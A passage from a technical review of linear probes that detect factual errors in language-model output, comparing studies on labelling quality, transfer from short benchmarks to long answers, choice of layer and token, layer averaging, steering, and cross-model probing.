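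The test scores are also hard to compare, because one is for biographies and the other is for LongFact claims, which may be harder to judge. It is fairer to compare the probes on the same kind of text. On LongFact claims, the biography probe scored 0.089 lower than the LongFact probe (0.711 against 0.800). On biographies, the LongFact probe scored 0.112 lower than the biography probe (0.750 against 0.862). By that measure, the varied LongFact training data transferred slightly worse, although the 0.862 is probably inflated, which makes the second gap look too large. The biography data also had only about half as many claims, if Han and colleagues reused the sets from their main test. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that varied subjects make a better training set.

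### How wrong labels affect training and test scores

A probe learns to match its labels, including the labeller's mistakes. In one of their two main checks of Claude Sonnet 4's entity labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person search the web for 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing the labels. The person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 92%.

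For the second check, a language model rewrote Wikipedia passages as conversational text and then inserted subtle errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. The researchers recorded where each error was, so they could also count the ones Claude missed. Claude found 729 (80.6%) of the 904 errors in 100 passages. In the unaltered text, it also flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked.

Claude correctly labelled every span it marked that contained an inserted error, so all 175 misses were errors it never marked as entities. These misses do little harm in training because their tokens count only as background, which has little weight in the loss at first and none by the end. But in testing, the researchers score only marked entities, so the published recall figures leave out the errors that Claude overlooked.

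False alarms matter more in training. A true entity that Claude flags enters the loss as a positive example with the full weight, so it teaches the probe to distrust correct text. False alarms also limit the score that a detector can get. Suppose that an answer has 100 entities, of which 20 are wrong, and that the labeller flags all 20 plus 13 of the 80 true ones at random. A perfect detector ranks the 20 real errors above everything else, but it can't separate the 13 mislabelled entities from the other 67 true ones. Its measured AUROC is

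(20 × 1 + 13 × 0.5) / 33 = 0.80

If 50 of the 100 entities were wrong, the same calculation would give 0.93.

Obeso and colleagues' linear probes scored above the first of these limits on LongFact answers. Either more of the entities were wrong than in the first example, or Claude raised fewer false alarms on real answers, or its false alarms weren't random. The last possibility is a concern because the details that Claude flags when it can't confirm them are probably mostly obscure facts, and the model is probably less certain of those too. A probe that gives high scores to obscure but true details would then match Claude's labels more often, and its AUROC would rise even though it was no better at detecting errors.

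Relabelling with a stronger model raised the probes' scores only slightly. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. With the new labels, the 8B model's probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923 and the 70B model's probe from 0.933 to 0.941. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes were therefore probably Sonnet's labelling errors. Sonnet and Opus come from the same company, so they could also share errors that this check can't detect.

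### Nineteen inputs and seven benchmarks

Most studies change the probe's input, the training data and the test at once. Srey and colleagues tried to vary them separately. They used seven question sets: three with short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two with yes-or-no answers (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and two with multiple-choice answers (CommonsenseQA and ARC). Each set supplied about 1,000 questions, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered the questions.

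For each model, a linear probe was trained on each of 19 inputs. Eight inputs come from the hidden states, five from the next-token probabilities and two from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on earlier ones. The other four combine different kinds of signal.

The table covers five of the 19. The lookback ratio compares the model's attention to the question with its attention to its own answer. The layer-by-layer probabilities are the ten highest next-token probabilities computed from each layer's hidden state. Internal variance consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states vary between layers, and the next-token entropy. The first AUROC column averages all five models, and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B only.

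| Input to the linear probe | Same dataset | Other dataset, same question type | Other question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last token's final hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Layer-by-layer probabilities | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

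Simple hidden-state and attention inputs did best on questions similar to the training data. They mostly kept their advantage on another dataset of the same type, but lost it when the type of question changed. Internal variance performed worse at first, but its performance barely declined. A probe with thousands of inputs can more easily learn patterns specific to one type of question than a probe with three. The ranking of the inputs changed considerably on Gemma-3-12B, so no single input is the safest choice for every model.

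Adding more labels had diminishing returns, with only modest gains on the benchmarks beyond 128 to 256 labels. When Srey and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on claims from biographies generated by Qwen-3-8B, the extra labels helped much more on biographies than elsewhere.

| Labelled biography claims | AUROC on the same set | Average AUROC on eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.648 | 0.581 |
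| 128 | 0.724 | 0.608 |
| 256 | 0.782 | 0.620 |

Going from 128 to 256 labels added 0.058 on the original set but only 0.012 on the others. This is better evidence for varied training data than the reversed-dataset test, because the probe and the test claims stay the same from row to row. It is still indirect, because nobody trained a probe on 256 labels spread across several subjects for comparison. A more flexible probe didn't help either. With 128 labels, a small neural network scored slightly higher than the linear probe on the original set (0.737 against 0.724) but lower on the others (0.572 against 0.608).

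Obeso and colleagues' results also suggest that linear probes can perform well with a moderate amount of training data. They trained probes for three more models on only 2,000 long answers each and got AUROCs of 0.820 to 0.848 on LongFact. The main probes, trained on over ten times as many answers, scored only slightly higher. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

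### Word overlap and model judges

One way to label a short answer that takes little compute is to count the words it shares with the reference answer. This fails when the reference is "United Kingdom" and the model writes "Britain". Srey and colleagues compared ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a language model used as a judge. A person checked 100 of Qwen-3-8B's answers from each of three datasets.

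| Labeller | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On the science questions in SciQ, labels based on word overlap matched the human checker's only slightly more often than chance. When the researchers varied the training labels and kept the test labels fixed, probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROCs. If the test labels came from the same judge, as they did by default, part of this advantage may come from matching the judge's labeling patterns. The judge's close agreement with the human checker suggests that this part is small.

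A judge that works on short answers can fail on claims from long ones. The same Gemini model labelled all 104 claims about books as true. About 89% of Qwen's claims about books were true by the study's final labels, so a judge that calls every claim true can look accurate while giving a probe no false examples to learn from. Srey and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4 mini for the long-form claims because it agreed more closely with human checkers.

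### Asking the model to reason first

The prompt also affects the training data, because it changes the text whose hidden states the probe reads. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to answer directly, to give one sentence of reasoning first, or to think step by step. On the multiple-choice questions, reasoning didn't make the answers less accurate, but it often made right and wrong answers harder for a probe to tell apart. One sentence of reasoning was generally worst for the probe. Step-by-step reasoning did less harm and occasionally matched or beat direct answers.

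They suggest that a single sentence of reasoning adds stock phrases but little evidence about whether the answer is right. A longer explanation contains more relevant content, but an input that averages over all the tokens may dilute it. To test for dilution, they removed sentences that didn't contribute to the reasoning, or averaged over only the reasoning or only the answer. The results were mixed and depended on the input, so dilution is at most a partial explanation.

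Mathematics was an exception. On MATH-500, reasoning made Gemma's answers more accurate and its mistakes easier to detect. Srey and colleagues recommend direct answers as a stable default for training data. They turned off the models' built-in thinking modes, so the experiment doesn't cover models that write long chains of thought by default.

### From short benchmarks to long-form claims

Srey and colleagues then tried the easier method that Obeso and colleagues had found inadequate. They trained linear probes on about 7,000 labelled answers from the seven benchmarks and applied them to claims from long answers without further training.

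For the long answers, Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 subjects, including people, books and cities. A hundred of the subjects were people from the *FActScore* data, and the other 400 formed eight sets of 50, including a second set of biographies. When asked about WiFi, Qwen named a Victor W. Grantham of Hewlett-Packard as the inventor, and the benchmark-trained probes flagged the claim.

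For comparison, the researchers trained probes with the same inputs on 256 labelled claims from the *FActScore* biographies. They also tested methods that need no labels, including next-token entropy and semantic entropy with five samples. Each cell below gives the AUROC for the *FActScore* biographies, followed by the average AUROC over the other eight sets.

| Method and training data | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
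|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, benchmarks | 0.549 / 0.577 | 0.558 / 0.587 | 0.551 / 0.551 |
| Hidden state, 256 biography claims | 0.782 / 0.620 | 0.741 / 0.594 | 0.661 / 0.562 |
| Internal variance, benchmarks | 0.673 / 0.681 | 0.710 / 0.591 | 0.775 / 0.660 |
| Internal variance, 256 biography claims | 0.714 / 0.641 | 0.693 / 0.584 | 0.774 / 0.661 |
| Layer-by-layer probabilities, benchmarks | 0.662 / 0.687 | 0.711 / 0.606 | 0.711 / 0.609 |
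| Next-token entropy, no training | 0.669 / 0.682 | 0.691 / 0.606 | 0.756 / 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.719 / 0.668 | 0.726 / 0.626 | 0.692 / 0.634 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that benchmark-trained probes with structured inputs, such as internal variance, are a useful starting point when no long-form labels exist. On average, these probes roughly matched semantic entropy while using only one answer. Results varied widely by subject, as the next table shows for the benchmark-trained internal-variance probe (IV) and semantic entropy (SE).

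| Subject | Qwen IV | Qwen SE | Gemma IV | Gemma SE | Llama IV | Llama SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* biographies | 0.673 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.726 | 0.775 | 0.692 |
| Other biographies | 0.702 | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.649 | 0.682 |
| Artworks | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.609 | 0.638 |
| Books | 0.645 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.594 |
| Cities | 0.672 | 0.683 | 0.608 | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.664 |
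| Events | 0.593 | 0.622 | 0.550 | 0.584 | 0.604 | 0.591 |
| Inventions | 0.699 | 0.668 | 0.698 | 0.673 | 0.690 | 0.607 |
| Landmarks | 0.677 | 0.728 | 0.561 | 0.612 | 0.659 | 0.598 |
| Movies | 0.778 | 0.701 | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.758 | 0.698 |

The probe does better in 13 of the 27 comparisons. It is better on most subjects for Llama and worse on most for Gemma. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, especially for Gemma, which made few mistakes on some subjects. Only about 29 of its 637 claims about books were false, so the AUROCs for that set have standard errors of about 0.05.

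Semantic entropy is also a fairly weak baseline. Srey and colleagues didn't test a method that compares each claim with whole sampled answers, an approach that worked much better in Bouchard and colleagues' tests.

Next-token entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.682, 0.606 and 0.662 on the eight other sets, almost the same as internal variance with 7,000 labels (0.681, 0.591 and 0.660). Entropy is one of the three numbers in internal variance, so it may account for most of the probe's success. Benchmark training added at most 0.02 on the *FActScore* biographies and nothing on average elsewhere.

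Differences in labelling may help explain why the biography-trained probes transferred poorly. Qwen's hidden-state probe scored 0.782 on the *FActScore* biographies but 0.647 on the other set of biographies, close to its average of 0.620 on all eight sets. The subject can't explain that fall, because both sets are about people and the prompts are nearly identical. GPT-5.4 mini had reference evidence when it judged the *FActScore* biographies but not when it judged the other sets. It accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in the first set of biographies and 67% in the second. The probe may have transferred better than its score suggests, but the people changed along with the labelling, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

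The probes could use activations from a model other than the one that wrote the text. On claims written by Qwen-3-8B, a combination of three benchmark-trained probes averaged 0.694 across the eight sets with Qwen-3-4B's activations, compared with 0.673 with Qwen-3-8B's own. With Gemma-3-12B's activations, the average was 0.623.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Obeso and colleagues conclude that a detector for long answers needs long-form training data, while Srey and colleagues report useful results without any. Their results agree for probes that read a hidden state. In Srey and colleagues' test, hidden-state probes trained on 7,000 benchmark answers scored only 0.55 to 0.56 on the *FActScore* biographies, and probes trained on 256 claims from those biographies scored 0.11 to 0.23 higher. The biography-trained probes did slightly better even on the eight other sets, for all three models.

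Srey and colleagues got their better results from inputs that summarise the model's uncertainty in fewer numbers, but on average these did no better than next-token entropy. Obeso and colleagues' trivia-trained probes also did about as well as token entropy, if the estimate of 0.75 is right. In both studies, then, detectors trained only on short answers did no better on long text than token entropy, which is calculated from probabilities the model already computes as it generates text.

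The sizes of the two gaps aren't comparable because Obeso and colleagues trained on one set of trivia and scored entities in running text, while Srey and colleagues trained on a mix of seven benchmarks, some of them multiple-choice, and scored rewritten claims. Srey and colleagues didn't test whether probes trained on long-form text work well on short answers, so that finding rests on Obeso and colleagues' experiment with one model.

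### What to label first

Someone building a probe should start with long answers from the model they plan to monitor, written to prompts like those its users send. The first few hundred labels should cover as many subjects as possible, because extra labels from one narrow set do little to improve the probe on other text. The builder should also reserve some subjects for testing. Otherwise, a probe that has only learned which people the model gets wrong will look better than it is.

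The held-out set also has to contain enough false claims. With 100 false and 400 true claims, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is low enough to detect a large improvement over next-token entropy but not a small one. A model that is right 95% of the time must generate about 2,000 claims to yield 100 false ones, so it makes sense to include subjects on which it is less accurate.

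Before paying for thousands of labels, the builder should have a person check a sample of them, including some text that the labeller didn't mark. Obeso and colleagues checked 50 entities that Claude had marked, so their check couldn't have revealed the errors it overlooked. If the trained probe doesn't beat next-token entropy on the held-out subjects, it is better to buy more varied long answers next than more trivia. The builder can add short answers with known solutions later at little cost. Where nobody can supply truth labels, the probe can be trained to predict semantic entropy instead.

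## Which layer and which token to read

Once the claims are labeled, the builder of a claim probe must choose which hidden state to train it on. Each claim produces hundreds of hidden states, and some are almost useless for the task.

### Why the last token works best

Llama processes text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the claim "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences," the first token comes before any mention of the fellowship. Given the same preceding text, every claim that starts with that token has the same hidden state there, so a probe must give them all the same score. By the full stop, the model has processed the whole claim.

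Han and colleagues compared token positions on Llama 3.1 8B. At the best layers, probes had a validation AUROC of 0.551 on the first token, 0.771 on the second-last, and 0.797 on the last. The first token may have scored slightly above 0.5 because the model makes more errors about some subjects than others, which makes the opening word a weak predictor of errors.

The gap between the last two tokens is harder to explain. The claims end in punctuation, so the second-last token is normally the end of the final word, and by then the model has processed all the facts. One possible reason for the gap is that the claims have a fixed format and always end in a full stop, while the second-last token might be part of "Sciences" in one claim and a year in another, which adds variation unrelated to truth.

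Han and colleagues also suggest that the last token is a bottleneck, where the model has to encode its confidence before finishing the claim. This is less convincing, because later tokens in a transformer can draw directly on all earlier ones, so the information doesn't have to pass through the full stop. They tested neither explanation.

A token probe has to classify each token before the sentence is finished. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that the signal of a hallucination may appear before the first wrong token, or only after the model has processed the mistake. They trained token probes on Llama 2 13B for summarising news articles, replying in a conversation using a supplied fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. In these tasks, a hallucination is anything the supplied text doesn't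 support, even if it is true.

One probe uses only the current token's hidden state, while another uses a learned weighted average of the hidden states of all the answer's tokens so far. The averaging probe achieved F1 scores of 0.54, 0.79 and 0.54 for marking hallucinated words on the three tasks, compared with 0.52, 0.77 and 0.54 for the single-token probe. Including earlier tokens therefore added little, probably because the current token's hidden state already contains information from them.

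### What changes from layer to layer

Each layer adds two vectors to a token's hidden state. Attention produces one by drawing on the current and earlier tokens, and a small neural network produces the other from the token's own state. The hidden state is therefore a running total. In the first layers it mostly identifies the token, and later layers add context and recalled facts. The final layer's state determines the probabilities of the next token. After a full stop, the next token usually starts a new sentence, so the last layers may keep less information about whether the previous claim was true. If so, a claim probe should work best in a middle layer, but this reasoning is conjecture.

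For completed text, the best layers were near the middle of the model. Han and colleagues read the last token and found that the best single layer in Llama 3.1 8B was layer 14 of 32. Lee and colleagues also read the last token and found the same best layer in that model, along with layer 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Their average AUROC dropped fairly little when they used a different layer, from 0.952 at the best layer to 0.941 at the middle one and 0.918 at the last.

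Obeso and colleagues read a much later layer, 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes reached 95% of peak performance as early as layer 4 of 40. They usually peaked between layers 10 and 20, although on summaries performance rose again from layer 30 and peaked at layer 40.

The layer-4 result is weaker than it sounds because guessing already scores well on F1, the measure used. On the conversation task, guessing scored 0.79 and the best single-layer probe scored 0.93, so 95% of that peak is 0.88, only two thirds of the way from guessing to the best probe. The task may also explain some of the success at early layers, because when the evidence is in the prompt, attention can compare the answer with it directly, without recalling any facts. Details absent from the source were easier to detect at every layer than contradictions of the source, which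 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Obeso and colleagues chose their layer by a fixed rule, so their results don't show that layer 30 is better than layer 14, even for their own task. It might be better because their probe reads tokens partway through a name or date, before the model has generated the rest. After the "20" in "2002", for example, the late layers have to compute probabilities for the possible endings, so they should contain information about how uncertain the model is of the year. At a full stop, the model has already generated the whole name or date.

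Their training method is another possible reason. The LoRA adapters sit in every layer before the probe, so placing the probe later lets training adjust more layers. But this can't explain why the plain linear probe did well at the same depth. Adapter training made Llama noticeably more cautious, as in the collagen example, only when the probe read the final layer.

Training the linear token probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B would show whether it works better at late layers. Han and colleagues' own data suggest that middle layers aren't always best for claim probes either. The five informative entries they picked from Llama 3.1 70B come from layers 77 and 78 of 80, about as deep as Obeso and colleagues read.

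### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

The usual procedure is to train one probe per layer, score them all on validation claims, and run only the highest-scoring probe on the test claims. Choosing the layer by its test score inflates the result, because the highest score is partly due to chance on those particular claims.

Suppose all 32 layers are equally good and differ only by chance. The best one will then exceed the true AUROC by about

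2.07 × s × √(1 − ρ)

where s is the standard error of each layer's score, ρ is the correlation between the layers' errors, and 2.07 is the expected maximum of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Han and colleagues' test on the 8B model had an s of about 0.011. If the errors were independent, the inflation would be 0.023. Layers that score the same claims tend to make the same mistakes, and with ρ = 0.8 it falls to 0.010. That is still as large as the differences between neighbouring model sizes in their main comparison. With a test set one tenth the size, it would be 0.033.

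Lee and colleagues checked for this bias by choosing the layer again using only the training part of each data split, so the scored examples could not influence the choice. They estimated the inflation at 0.010 at most.

Validation data can also point to the wrong layer if it resembles the training data too closely. When Han and colleagues trained on biographies and tested on LongFact, the best validation layer was 26 but the best test layer was 14. The 0.711 they marked for that test is the score at layer 14, and choosing the layer by validation, as is usual, would have given a lower score. Layer 26 may be better for recognising which people the model gets wrong. Validation claims, like test claims, should therefore cover subjects absent from the training set.

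### Averaging over layers

A builder can avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) trains a logistic regression probe at each layer and averages the probes' weighted sums before applying a sigmoid. Each probe reads a single attention head, one of several that work in parallel within a layer, at the last token of the prompt.

They tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of their four benchmarks involve deciding whether a statement in the prompt is true, which resembles a claim probe's task. One of these, TrueFalse, comes from Azaria and Mitchell. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, the method predicts whether the model's answer will contain an error before the model starts writing it. None of the benchmarks tests claims taken from the model's own long answers.

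The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the three statement benchmarks. The single layer is the one that best separated true from false statements in the training data, and it could differ between the five data splits. "Fitted weights" means that the program learned how much weight to give each layer.

| Benchmark | Layer chosen most often | Single layer | Fitted weights | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
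| HaluEval2 | 28 | 0.824 | 0.838 | 0.836 |
| TrueFalse | 21 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.973 |
| HELM | 13 | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.888 |

The chosen layer varied widely, even within one model. On HELM with Qwen2.5-7B, each of the five splits led to a different layer. The plain average beat the single layer in all 18 combinations of model and statement benchmark, by 0.0055 to 0.0515.

Averaging helps because the layers' errors partly cancel. Let d be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores are roughly normally distributed,

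AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. On HELM, averaging raised Llama 3.1 8B's d from 1.52 to 1.75, for which the formula predicts AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89, close to the measured values. If m layers are equally good and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies d by

√(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

The increase on HELM matches what 32 such layers would give if ρ were about 0.74. At that correlation, eight layers would raise d by 14%, and all 32 would raise it by 16%.

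With the full data, fitted weights never performed more than 0.0072 better or worse than the plain average. Fitting weights for 32 layers requires estimating 528 variances and covariances, which takes a lot of data. When Guo and colleagues cut the data for this step to one sixteenth, fitted weights did worse than the plain average in every case, by 0.002 to 0.092.

Combining layers helped much less in studies that used whole hidden states. Han and colleagues gained almost nothing by joining five neighbouring layers into one long input. Lee and colleagues scored 0.952 with the single best layer, 0.954 when they averaged the probes from the five best layers, and 0.944 when they averaged all layers. CH-Wang and colleagues gained 0.01 to 0.02 in F1. Joining all layers didn't always help in Srey and colleagues' tests.

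This is probably because a hidden state already combines the contributions of all earlier layers. A single attention head in Llama 3.1 8B gives only 128 numbers from one layer, so adding others can help much more. Guo and colleagues also chose the single layer using training data instead of separate validation data, which may have led to poor choices and made averaging look better.

They included a version of Han and colleagues' probe among their baselines, with erratic results. On TrueFalse, its AUROC was 0.977 with Mistral Small 24B but only 0.541 with Llama 3.1 8B, where another linear probe reached 0.970. A problem with the setup is more likely than a failure of the method, so these figures shouldn't count against claim probes.

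### Why a weighted sum is enough

Han and colleagues compared logistic regression with the nonlinear XGBoost, using either one layer or five. The four combinations had peak validation AUROCs between 0.792 and 0.803, so a nonlinear probe could add at most about 0.01 on these claims.

Lee and colleagues explain this by the mean shift, the difference between the average hidden states of hallucinated text (μ₁) and factual text (μ₀):

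δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The simplest possible probe scores a hidden state h by the weighted sum δ·h.

Removing δ reduced detection to chance, but a linear probe would do little better than guessing after this step on almost any dataset. The removal makes the factual and hallucinated averages identical, so every weighted sum also has the same average for both kinds of text. A small neural network with 256 units provides better evidence, because it could have used nonlinear patterns. Its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

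Logistic regression reached 0.952, compared with 0.834 for δ alone, because it can also cancel noise that several entries share. Suppose entry A averages one unit higher in hallucinated text, entry B has the same average in both groups, and both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. δ gives B no weight, so d is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76. But if A and B have a correlation of 0.8 within each group, much of the noise in A can be predicted from B. The weighted sum A − 0.8B, which is still a linear probe, removes that part and raises d to 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88.

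The best weights of this kind are Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the entries vary together. For 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million separate numbers, too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand examples. Lee and colleagues therefore used a standard method that pulls the noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern. The resulting weights scored 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between δ and logistic regression.

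This evidence all comes from text that the models read but didn't write. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues applied the δ learned from supplied TruthfulQA answers to the model's own answers. That δ had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing, and was almost at right angles to the direction for the model's own text. The pilot doesn't rule out a mean shift in generated text, but its direction would have to be learned again. For long answers, Han and colleagues' comparison with XGBoost is more relevant evidence that a linear probe is enough, though it covers only one model.

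### Probes on a few entries, and a steering test

Han and colleagues used the weights of a trained probe to choose the five informative entries for each model. They report that probes trained on these entries alone had validation AUROCs comparable to those of probes that could use every entry. The full probes had a strong L1 penalty, which may have lowered their scores.

Five entries can plausibly do this well even though each is weak. The most informative one in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.323 on supported claims and 0.214 on unsupported ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.195. Its d is therefore 0.56, and its AUROC alone would be about 0.65. If the noise in the five entries were independent, combining them would give an AUROC of about 0.76. That estimate is probably a little high, since entries that look good partly by chance are more likely to be chosen.

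The signal seems to be spread so widely that many different small sets of entries would work. Han and colleagues call the selected entries "factuality neurons", but they needn't be special. Lee and colleagues found that 200 selected entries, about 5% of the total, recovered 98.3% of the full probe's AUROC, but 100 random entries still reached an AUROC of 0.840. The 20 highest-ranked entries also changed with the training data, and only four appeared in every split.

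In their steering test, Han and colleagues held each chosen entry at an extreme value, generally two standard deviations beyond its average for supported claims. The share of true claims in biographies rose in the 8B model, and also rose from 28.6% to 31.6% in the 3B model, from 56.8% to 60.9% in the 70B model and from 60.6% to 62.7% in Gemma 2 9B.

A model could raise that share by making fewer claims. But F1 on LongFact, which also depends on how many facts an answer supplies, rose from 0.538 to 0.553 in the 3B model and from 0.588 to 0.622 in the 8B model.

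The choice of people can affect accuracy more than these changes do. Before steering, the 70B model's accuracy was 56.8% on the ten people in this test but 71.4% on the 30 in the main test. Han and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement (p < 0.01), but they used the six before-and-after pairs of averages as the data for their significance test. The result therefore ignores variation between people, and it counts two of the models twice.

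Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions and compared δ with ten random directions, a control that Han and colleagues didn't include. Strengthening δ made the answers less truthful, and removing it made them more truthful. This is better evidence that a direction found by a probe can affect a model's output. But Lee and colleagues tested a whole direction on short answers, so their result doesn't establish that Han and colleagues' five entries affect what a model writes in a biography.

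## Probes on other models' text and on unfamiliar tasks

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies don't provide for systems such as GPT-4o mini. A separate reader model can process the finished text instead. Han and colleagues tested this by applying probes trained on one model's claims to claims from other models.

### One model's claims, another model's hidden states

Each cell gives the AUROC of a reader's probe on claims about people.

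| Generator | Llama 3B reader | Llama 8B reader | Llama 70B reader | Llama 405B reader | Gemma 2 9B reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.722 | 0.741 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.745 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.700 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.758 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.691 | 0.708 | – |
| InstructGPT | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.701 | – | 0.612 |
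| ChatGPT | 0.689 | 0.698 | 0.650 | – | 0.604 |
| PerplexityAI | 0.623 | 0.628 | 0.605 | – | 0.551 |

On the 405B model's claims, the 8B and 70B readers performed about as well as the 405B model itself. Their scores were slightly higher, but the differences are within the margin of error. The 3B reader was clearly worse, at 0.700.

On text from models outside the Llama family, most scores are lower and a larger reader isn't always better. All the readers did worst on PerplexityAI's biographies, perhaps because that system used web pages to find facts that the readers had never learned. Some of the drop could also come from the change in format or labels, because human annotators revised and labelled the claims by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, whereas programs split and labelled the Llama claims.

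Obeso and colleagues ran a similar test with token probes on five models from four families. They trained each probe on its own model's answers and then used it to score the other models' answers. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score when a model read its own text. Probes on larger readers did better on every model's text, and all the probes did better on text from smaller models. The researchers suggest that large models state true facts that are missing from a small reader, so its probe can't identify them as true. This explanation doesn't fit Han and colleagues' result, in which the probe on an 8B reader did better on the 405B model's claims than on the 8B model's own.

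These were LoRA probes, so the result is only indirect evidence about linear probes. Larger readers also had more adapter weights to train. In a related test, a probe on Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or Llama 3.1 8B's. Labelled text from one model can therefore help train a detector for another.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to locate the exact token where a hallucination starts. They found that another model's hidden states could work as well as the generator's or better, even when the other model was smaller. However, the generators' own hidden states were a weak baseline. The most precise classifier on SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, found 23% of the starting tokens, and 46% of its flags were wrong. The classifiers were also nonlinear, and one of the three test sets contained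 57 hallucinations.

### Plausibility or private uncertainty?

If a smaller model can judge a claim as well as the model that wrote it, the probe may not rely on information that only the generator has. In the case of the false claim about Alexander Vovin's fellowship, the generator's hidden state might encode that it was guessing which honour to name. It might instead encode that the claim fits poorly with what the model has learned about Vovin, in which case any other model that has learned enough about him could have a similar signal.

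Having written the text gives the generator no advantage here. Given the same preceding text, a transformer computes the same hidden state for a token whether it has just generated the token or is reading it back. Any signal that only the generator has must therefore come from what it learned in training. In Han and colleagues' test, the generator has even less information to draw on, because every model sees only the rewritten claim.

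The tie on the 405B model's claims and the small loss in Obeso and colleagues' test support the plausibility explanation, but both are also compatible with a probe that detects uncertainty. Language models learn from overlapping text, so a linguist who is obscure to one model is probably obscure to the others. The reading model's uncertainty could then serve as a proxy for the generating model's.

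Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, designed a test to separate the signal private to one model from the signal that models share. They trained linear probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. Each probe's input was a representation of the question taken from either the model that would answer it or a different model.

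On the full test sets, the answering model's probe did about as well as the best outside probe for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a signal specific to the answering model. On about 80% of the factual questions, any two models were either both right or both wrong. At that rate, a probe that perfectly detected whether Gemma would succeed would also predict Llama's success correctly on 80 questions out of 100 and wrongly on the other 20, without any information specific to Llama.

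They therefore tested the same probes only on the questions where the two models' results differed. On factual questions, the answering model's own probe now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with a gain of about 5%. On mathematics it still had no advantage. The advantage on factual questions grew in deeper layers, which would make sense if the model recalls stored facts as it processes the question.

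This is good evidence that hidden states carry some model-specific information about facts. The size of the advantage doesn't apply to ordinary text, though, because the questions were selected in a way that hurts the outside probe. On these questions, signs that Gemma will succeed lead the probe to predict that Llama will too, but Llama fails. The probes also read only short questions, before the model had written an answer.

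A probe could also succeed by detecting wording that tends to accompany errors, without assessing the facts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this in a model that passes text through the same layers several times. Among 412 responses that hadn't stated an answer within 48 tokens, hidden states predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But only 45 of those answers were wrong, and across questions the hidden states predicted no better than a language model fine-tuned to read the same text.

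Lucky guesses would be a more direct test for long-form answers. Suppose a model correctly writes that Vovin won a prize in 2009, but gives many different years when asked for the date 20 times. A probe that measures the generator's uncertainty should score the claim low, while a probe on a reader model that has learned the date should score it high. If the generator instead gives the same false date all 20 times, the first probe should miss the error and the second should catch it.

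A fair test would train both probes on the same claims and labels, but Han and colleagues changed both the training claims and the model reading them. If the generator's probe also classified the lucky guesses as true and the repeated errors as false, it would be measuring more than uncertainty. The evidence so far suggests that most of the signal is shared across models and a smaller part is specific to the generator.

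### Probes that fail on a new task

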